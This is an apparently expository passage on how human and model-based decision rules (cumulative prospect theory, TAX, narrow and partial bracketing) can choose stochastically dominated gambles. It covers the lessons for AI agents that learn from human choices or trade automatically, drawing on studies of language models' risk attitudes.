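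- The score is the average prize under the final weights.

| | Branch | Share of final weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 90%: $96 | 39.5% | |
| | 5%: $14 | 27.6% | |
| | 5%: $12 | 32.8% | 45.8 |
| G− | 85%: $96 | 36.7% | |
| | 5%: $90 | 25.9% | |
| | 10%: $12 | 37.3% | 63.1 |

The small prizes in G+ have a total probability of 10% but receive 60% of the weight, because there are two of them and each takes weight from the $96 branch. In G−, the same 10% is a single branch and receives 37% of the weight.

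In the split form, corresponding branches of the two gambles have the same probabilities and therefore the same final weights, so the gamble with better prizes must score higher. With four branches, each transfer is a fifth of the starting weight instead of a quarter, and the model gives 53.1 to G+ and 51.4 to G−. This is consistent with people violating dominance less often in the split form.

Birnbaum and Navarrete also fitted TAX and CPT to each student's choices, using the same number of parameters for each model, and TAX fitted most students better. *Stochastic representation decision theory* offers another possible explanation of why the recipe works. It assumes that people sometimes attend to the prizes and neglect the probabilities. It predicts that up to about 65% of people will choose G− in the first pair, and that nobody will favour the dominated gamble when the dominance is evident.

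### What a learner takes from these choices

Suppose an agent learns from a dataset in which 70% of people chose G−, the dominated gamble. A model that always gives the dominating gamble at least an even chance must underestimate this share by at least 20 percentage points. More data will not help, because the error comes from the constraint. A model flexible enough to match the 70% must rank G− higher, so an agent that picks the model's top-ranked gamble will choose a dominated one.

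Fitting CPT with a noise term does not avoid the difficulty. Since increasing weights never favour G−, the model can predict at most a 50% chance that people choose it. Raising the estimate of how randomly people choose can bring the prediction close to 50%, but it also distorts predictions for choices where people are quite consistent.

Flexibility also doesn't help if the input leaves out the information that people respond to. A neural network that receives only the probability of each prize can't distinguish the merged form from the split form, so it predicts the same share for both. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 43%, which is 25 points too low for one form and 25 points too high for the other. The network ranks G+ higher with this mix, but would rank G− higher if most examples were merged. Whether it respects dominance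 would therefore depend on how the experimenters displayed the gambles.

Which error is worse depends on the agent's job. A program that forecasts which lottery tickets people will buy should reproduce the violations, but one that buys tickets for someone should not, unless the buyer would still want G− after seeing exactly what it pays. The simplest arrangement is to use a flexible model to predict choices and a second model, constrained to have increasing weights as in the previous section, to make them. The constraint stops the second model from ranking a dominated option above the one that dominates it, but the model's value function and weights can still be wrong if the programmer fits them to mistaken choices.

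It may seem easier to keep the human model and convert every pair of gambles to the split form before scoring. For TAX, this ensures that the dominating gamble wins each direct comparison, but it makes preferences cyclic. Add a sure $55, which scores 55 however it is split:

- G− beats the sure $55, by 63.1 to 55.
- The sure $55 beats G+, by 55 to 45.8.
- G+ beats G−, by 53.1 to 51.4 in the split form.

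As with Kahneman and Tversky's editing stage, the repair corrects the inflated score of G− only when G+ is the alternative.

### Networks trained on thousands of gambles

Researchers have trained neural networks on much larger sets of human choices, most of which do not follow Birnbaum's recipe. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained on two of these datasets, CPC15 and choices13k. CPC15 contains choices that 446 people made on 150 problems in laboratories. Choices13k covers more than 13,000 problems that people answered online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One gamble dominates the other in 16% of those problems.

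In 95% of the dominance problems in CPC15, between 84% and 100% of answers favoured the dominating gamble. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%. Each network learned the pattern in its own dataset, and the one trained on choices13k never made extreme predictions. Whether one gamble dominated the other was among the best predictors of where the two networks disagreed.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had answered less carefully. To test this, they added two kinds of noise to the network trained on laboratory choices. They assumed that some online participants guess, and that the rest are less decisive than people in a laboratory, with the log-odds of their choices multiplied by a constant factor below one. The best fit had 28% of participants guessing and a factor of 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose the dominating gamble, this model predicts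 that 76% of online participants would. Adding this noise closed more than half of the gap in accuracy between the laboratory-trained network and those trained on the online data.

Noise of this kind moves the share of choices for the dominated gamble towards one half but never past it, so it can't produce the 70% majorities found with Birnbaum's recipe. The ranges imply that at most one dominance problem in twenty in either dataset had a majority for the dominated gamble. A network can therefore predict these datasets well on average whether or not it predicts such majorities in problems built from the recipe.

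How often an agent takes the dominated gamble also depends on how it uses such a network. If it takes the option that the network predicts will be most popular, it will nearly always avoid the dominated gamble in problems like these. If it imitates people by choosing each option as often as they do, it can take the dominated gamble up to 38% of the time in the problems within that range. Thomas and colleagues mention two models that handle these problems separately. One is BEAST, a psychological model of risky choice, and the other is by Peterson and his co-workers, who released choices13k.

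In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) fits the same online data with a mixture of twelve simple rules, such as comparing the most likely payoffs or avoiding regret. Most of the rules simplify both gambles and recommend one if its simplified version dominates the other's. A rule may therefore apply dominance correctly to simplified gambles that lack the relevant details. For instance, the most likely payoff is $96 for both G+ and G−, so comparing these payoffs can't separate them.

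The mixture's weights vary with features of the problem, and its mean squared error is 0.0117, close to the 0.0114 of the best neural benchmark. Rules that represent inattention account for about half of its predictions. This supports the suspicion that many violations in the online data are careless answers, which an agent has no reason to copy.

### Risk attitudes and framing in language models

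Most experiments that offer gambles to language models measure attitudes to risk, not whether the models' choices respect dominance. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of prospects. It varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs appeared as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered each version ten times.

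The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like a program that maximises the average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, and order and framing made little difference to their choices. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5, and order and framing had large effects. The human participants' correlation was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked prospects on which people tend not to maximise the average payoff. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

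A program that maximises the average payoff never chooses a dominated option, so the reasoning models would probably avoid one if they calculated correctly. The conversational models are more concerning. If the order of the options affects them just as strongly when one option dominates, they will sometimes choose the dominated one because of its position. But the study's prospects do not test either prediction.

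In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked older models from four companies six classic psychology questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences: Claude 3 Opus did so on four of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 2 on one. On beliefs, larger and more advanced models gave less human-like answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility made its answers modestly more rational.

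These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were the least human-like. The results probably differ because the models in the older study had not had the same training in mathematical reasoning.

Human-like answers in such tests are usually not dominated choices. In one question, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In a second, they receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second, although both questions offer the same final amounts. This violates expected utility, but neither question contains a dominated option, and CPT can allow both answers.

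Estimating probability weighting doesn't test dominance either. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits a model of risky choice to several language models' choices in a gambling task. All the language models distorted probabilities more than people did, overweighting likely events and underweighting unlikely ones. GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse, while Claude, DeepSeek and o4-mini sought risk. Any of these attitudes is compatible with dominance if the weighting function is increasing.

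### Dominated gambles, slips and stable preferences

One preregistered experiment from 2026 did offer dominated options. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In separate calls, the models chose between two gambles and set a selling price for each. In 28 pairs, one gamble had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. In another eight pairs, one gamble dominated the other. Each task was repeated ten times in each of three prompt formats, for a total of 25,920 calls, of which 1,920 were choices between a dominating and a dominated gamble.

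In the main prompt format, choices and prices disagreed 48% of the time on the 28 ordinary pairs at the lowest settings and 31% at the highest. When they disagreed, the model usually chose the gamble with the better chance but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Disagreement was low on the eight dominance pairs, which suggests that the models could compare gambles when there was no trade-off.

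But the measure tracks how often a model's choices and prices disagree, not how often it chooses the dominated gamble. If q is the share of choices for one gamble and v is the share of comparisons in which that gamble has the higher price, the rate of disagreement is q(1 − v) + (1 − q)v. A model that always chose the dominated gamble and always priced it higher would score zero. Low disagreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often the models chose the dominated gamble. The dominance in these eight pairs is also plain, and people do well on such pairs too, so the results don't show what the models would do with Birnbaum's recipe.

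A single dominated choice by a language model may be due to chance, because most models generate text partly at random. Repeating the question helps show whether it is. A model that chooses G− in 5 of 100 runs probably ranks G+ higher and occasionally errs, while one that chooses G− in 95 has a steady tendency to choose the worse gamble, at least for that wording.

Even a steady tendency may not reflect one underlying ranking. Many methods assume that a language model has a single ranking and that its inconsistent answers are random noise. Under this assumption, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this prediction on moral dilemmas with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Large violations were more common than noise around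 one ranking would produce, and differences in prompt or order could not explain them. If the same holds for gambles, a model might consistently rank G+ higher in one context and G− higher in another.

A direct test would offer a language model recipe pairs in both merged and split form, in both orders, with many repetitions. If the model chose the dominated gamble mainly in the merged form, it would make the same error as people, and converting the input to the split form should help in a direct comparison. If its choice depended on the order of the options, the cause would be position, not how it weighs prizes and probabilities. The test should use new amounts and probabilities, because the $12, $14, $90 and $96 gambles have appeared in many papers since the 1990s, and a model may recall the right answer.

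## Dominated combinations of separately acceptable choices

When an agent makes several choices whose payoffs add up, each choice can respect dominance even though the combination violates it. This can happen when the agent brackets narrowly, meaning that it evaluates each decision on its own, from a fresh reference point.

### The paired problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to read two decision problems and then answer both.

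| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Neither option dominates the other in either decision, but B and C together dominate A and D together. Even so, 73% of the students chose A and D, which give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose B and C, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so both outcomes are $10 better. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose B and C. In a version with amounts one-fiftieth as large and real payments for one participant in ten, 60% still chose A and D.

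CPT with the 1992 parameters also selects a dominated combination if the sure gain is slightly larger. When the sure gain is $240, CPT ranks B higher. At $247, it scores the sure gain at about 127.5 and B at 126.9, so it selects the sure gain. In the second decision, it scores the sure loss at −762 and D at −615, so it selects D. Together, the sure gain and D give a 25% chance of winning $247 and a 75% chance of losing $753, which is $3 worse than B and C in either outcome.

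The same rule avoids this mistake when it scores the combined prospects, giving −440 to B and C and −442 to the pair it chose before. It ranks a third combination, B and D with independent draws, above both, at −420.

### How often people do it

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They told participants a day in advance about a £22 attendance fee, so that losses would feel more real. Each person saw one version.

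| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, real payments, amounts up to £10 | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, hypothetical, same amounts | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, hypothetical, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| One choice among the four combinations, real payments | 45 | 0% |

The difference between real and hypothetical payments was not statistically significant. In the last version, 51% chose B and D, the combination that the 1992 rule ranks first.

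A representative sample of Americans also made hypothetical choices in a survey. For the original pair in dollars, 66% chose the dominated combination when they saw two decisions, and 6% chose it when they saw the combinations. In a new pair, people chose between a sure gain of $1,500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or $2,100, and then between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. No combination could lose money overall, but half the respondents still took the sure gain and the risky loss. That combination gives an even chance of $500 or $1,500, while the opposite choices give an even chance of $500 or $1,600.

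In another pair, however, 29% of respondents chose the dominated combination even when the survey had added everything up for them. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

"Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices" estimates that people made about 89% of the survey decisions with narrow brackets. This relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function. A cruder calculation that lets tastes vary freely also suggests that narrow bracketing was common. In the two survey versions it covers, at most a third of the choices could have come from people who combined their decisions and preferred more money to less.

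Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, found narrow bracketing even when combining the choices took only trivial arithmetic. They paid online workers to decode sequences of letters. Some chose between totals, such as 15 or 30 sequences. Others had to do 15 sequences anyway and chose whether to do 15 more, for the same total work and pay. In one scenario, the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences and the second group only $2.07. The effort of adding 15 and 15 can hardly explain that gap, so avoiding arithmetic is probably not the only reason people bracket narrowly.

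### Which rules are at risk

Caution about gains and boldness about losses can lead to the dominated combination in the paired problem, but Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a much smaller change in attitude toward risk is enough.

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble, and its risk premium is its average payoff minus that amount. If adding the same sum to every payoff changes the risk premium by more than some amount δ, there is a pair of independent decisions in which a narrow bracketer gives up δ.

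The proof constructs the two decisions, and the 1992 rule can serve as an example. B is D with $1,000 added to every payoff.

- B averages $250 and has a certainty equivalent of about $245.70, so its risk premium is about $4.
- D averages −$750 and has a certainty equivalent of about −$587.70, so its risk premium is about −$162.

The agent chooses a sure $246 over B, and D over a sure loss of $588. Together, these choices give it a 25% chance of winning $246 and a 75% chance of losing $754. The opposite choices would have given it a 25% chance of winning $412 and a 75% chance of losing $588, which is $166 better in both cases. The $166 is almost the full difference between the two premiums.

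Among expected-utility rules, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) never produce a dominated combination when applied to each choice separately. Their utility function is a straight line or an exponential curve, so adding $1,000 to every payoff raises the certainty equivalent by exactly $1,000. Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a utility function to their survey and calculate from it that a single pair of decisions could make the typical respondent give up about $183.

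For other rules, a constant risk premium is not enough to rule out dominated combinations. One example is Quiggin's rule with w(p) = p² and value equal to money, where adding a sum to every payoff adds the same sum to the score. The two decisions are independent.

| | Chosen option | Score | Rejected option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 25%: $200; 50%: $100; 25%: nothing | 62.5 | 50%: $136; 50%: $36 | 61 |
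| Second decision | a sure $26 | 26 | 50%: $100; 50%: nothing | 25 |

The chosen options add up to $226, $126 or $26, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The rejected ones add up to $236, $136 or $36 with the same probabilities.

To avoid dominated totals, a narrow bracketer needs an additive rule, one for which the certainty equivalent of the sum of two independent prospects equals the sum of their certainty equivalents. Choosing the higher certainty equivalent in each decision then also gives the highest one for the total, so if the rule is strictly increasing, no other available total dominates the chosen one. If a rule isn't additive, a construction like the one in the table, or the earlier one with B and D, produces a dominated total.

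Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, work out every rule that respects dominance and adds up in this way. All of them are weighted averages of CARA certainty equivalents,

Kₐ(X) = (1/a) × ln E[exp(aX)],

for different values of a, where a = 0 stands for the ordinary average and the extreme values of a for the lowest and highest payoffs. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) proves that if the rule must also add up for prospects that depend on each other, only the ordinary average is left.

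A rule whose separate choices never combine into a dominated total must treat a gamble the same way wherever the reference point is set, so the reference point has no effect on its choices. Any rule whose attitude to risk changes at the reference point can therefore produce a dominated total if it evaluates each choice separately, however well behaved its weighting functions are.

### The 2026 theorem on brackets

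Real decision makers may combine some things and not others. Someone might consider salary and investments together but treat rental income separately. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study all such groupings. In their model, the decision maker sorts sources of income into brackets, finds the certainty equivalent of the total income in each bracket, and adds these up:

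U = CE(total of bracket 1) + CE(total of bracket 2) + …

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) had used the same kind of sum for two separately evaluated lotteries.

Ke and Zhang prove that U respects dominance over total income only if it equals the expected utility of total income, as if there were a single bracket. Partial bracketing therefore fails to respect dominance, as narrow bracketing does.

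Sources that depend on each other show why the result is so strict. Suppose one source pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. Together they pay exactly $100. An agent that brackets the sources separately and values an even chance of $100 at $40 would rather take a sure $41 from each, so it ends up with $82 instead of $100. An agent that values the even chance at $60 would rather keep both bets than take a sure $59 from each, so it ends up with $100 instead of $118. Only an agent that values every prospect at its average payoff avoids all such mistakes, and bracketing makes no difference to that agent's choices.

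The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The decision maker uses expected utility inside each bracket, with a smooth and strictly increasing utility function.
- It adds the certainty equivalents of the brackets.
- Dominance must hold for every joint distribution of the sources, including ones like the coin example.
- Two prospects with the same distribution of total income must rank equally.

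If dominance only has to hold for independent sources, brackets are possible again, but only with the same CARA utility function in each. Ke and Zhang also prove that, except where the brackets make no difference, the decision maker respects dominance over a group of sources exactly when they all fall in one bracket. Coarser brackets therefore preserve dominance over more groups. The person in the example above respects dominance over salary and investments, which share a bracket, but can violate it over salary and rent.

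This theorem does not cover CPT, because CPT distorts probabilities within a bracket. Rabin and Weizsäcker's result does cover CPT, since their proof requires only certainty equivalents and a rule that always ranks a dominating option above the one it dominates.

### Agents that weight rewards step by step

The objective proposed by Prashanth and colleagues applies CPT to the total reward of an episode, while other designs apply it at every learning step. The simplest of these scores each reward separately, as a gain or loss relative to zero, and adds up the scores. If one step offers a choice between $247 and B, and a later step offers a choice between C and D, an agent built this way takes the dominated pair.

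Adding the values of separate rewards can lead an agent to prefer a smaller total even when nothing is uncertain. Under the 1992 value function, two rewards of $50 score 31.3 each, or 62.5 together, while a single reward of $109 scores 62.1. An agent that adds these scores prefers $100 in two parts to $109 in one. Ke and Zhang point out the same problem for sums of concave utilities. They add certainty equivalents instead, which avoids the problem because the certainty equivalent of a sure amount is the amount itself.

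Loss aversion does more damage. If the agent can pay $50 at one step to receive $100 at the next, the payment scores −70.4 and the reward 57.5, so the agent refuses a certain profit of $50. Many useful plans begin with a loss, so a designer who adds loss aversion at each step to make an agent careful may get one that rejects such plans.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman name two procedures that would preserve dominance in the paired problem. One is to add up the outcomes before evaluating them, and the other is to rank prospects by their average payoff. For a learning agent, ranking by average payoff is ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding up the outcomes first requires applying CPT to the total, and Lepel and Barakat showed that the policy may then have to keep track of the reward so far.

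An agent can still choose a dominated combination if it mixes a score for the total with scores for the separate steps. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove this for expected utility with any smooth, increasing utility function that doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). However small the weight on the separate scores, some pair of independent decisions leads to a dominated total.

### Agents that re-plan from a new reference point

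An agent that scores the whole remaining total may still move its reference point as it goes along. In Tversky and Kahneman's racetrack example, a bettor has lost $140 and can bet $10 on a long shot that would win $140. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 in 16. If the reference point is the money the bettor arrived with, the 1992 rule scores the bet at −153 and going home at −174, so the bettor bets. If the reference point has moved to the money left, the bet scores −2.7 and going home scores 0, so the bettor goes home.

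Either answer may be acceptable. The trouble starts when the agent plans with one reference point and acts with another. Suppose it has two options:

- It can lose $495 and stop.
- It can lose $500 and then decide whether to take an even chance of winning or losing $100.

Measured from the starting point, losing $500 and then gambling gives an even chance of losing $400 or $600. The 1992 rule scores this at −524 and the loss of $495 at −529, so the agent pays the $500, intending to gamble. The reference point then moves, and the same gamble becomes an even chance of gaining or losing $100. This scores −35, so the agent declines it and has lost $500 when it could have lost $495.

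### Can others exploit such an agent?

The argument that separately acceptable choices can combine into a dominated total is a version of the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, for any narrow bracketer (someone who evaluates each choice separately) who is not risk-neutral, some series of choices between correlated gambles leads to a dominated total.

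In a simple example, a raffle seller offers an agent 100 tickets, one at a time, for $1.50 each. One of the tickets will win $100. Under the 1992 rule, a 1% chance of gaining $98.50 scores 3.1 and a 99% chance of losing $1.50 scores −3.0, so the agent buys the ticket. If it judges every ticket separately, it buys all 100, pays $150 and wins $100. The seller makes $50 without risk, and the agent would have kept that $50 by refusing every offer.

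**Others must be able to choose the offers.** The seller needs to know roughly how much the agent will pay, since it would refuse at $1.60, but a few trial offers would be enough to find out. The seller also must not face competition, because rivals could make money at any price above $1 and would push the price down. The paired problem is harder to exploit because its second decision offers only losses, so nobody would enter it voluntarily. Someone would have to find an agent that already owed money. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have not explored whether people seeking profit would want, or be able, to induce dominated choices.

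An agent can lose money even without an exploiter. As they point out, a narrow bracketer who faces many varied decisions makes a dominated choice overall if its choices in just one pair of them combine into a dominated one. An exploiter makes such pairs more frequent and more expensive, so an agent that trades automatically with strangers is more exposed than one that controls a heating system.

**An agent chooses a dominated combination only if it fails to connect its choices.** In the raffle, it can avoid the dominated combination without looking ahead. If it scores the next ticket together with everything it already holds, it buys one ticket and stops, because two tickets score −0.9. In the $500 loss example, looking ahead is enough. An agent that foresees that it will decline the gamble takes the $495 loss.

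But foresight doesn't always help an agent whose reference point will move. Suppose a coin flip pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent then faces one more choice.

| | Chosen option | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | 75% chance of losing the $1,000 | a sure loss of $600 |
| After tails | a sure $247 | 25% chance of $1,000 |

If the reference point resets after the flip, the 1992 rule makes the choices in the middle column. Together, they give a 12.5% chance of $1,000, a 50% chance of $247 and otherwise nothing. The rejected options give the same chances, but with $400 in place of $247. The agent can predict this before the flip and still make the same choices, because it has no earlier choice to change. To avoid this, it would have to bind itself in advance or keep its original reference point. From the original reference point, the choice after heads is between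 a sure $400 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the rule takes the $400.

**Choosing a dominated combination is a mistake only if the total is all that matters.** Ke and Zhang describe a policy that gives one unit of income to one of two people, chosen with equal probability. The total is always one unit, but a policymaker who dislikes inequality might accept a slightly smaller total to divide it equally. That choice isn't a mistake, even though it is dominated in total income. Similarly, someone who needs money every week and can't borrow may be better off with $50 twice than $109 once.

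Feelings about news might also justify treating risks separately. If results arrive at different times, each may bring its own pleasure or disappointment, and Rabin and Weizsäcker accept that separate treatment can then be rational. They reject this defence for their own experiments, where the results of both gambles arrived together. It is also hard to apply to an agent that manages one account for someone who looks only at the final balance, because nothing makes up for the $50 that person lost in the raffle.
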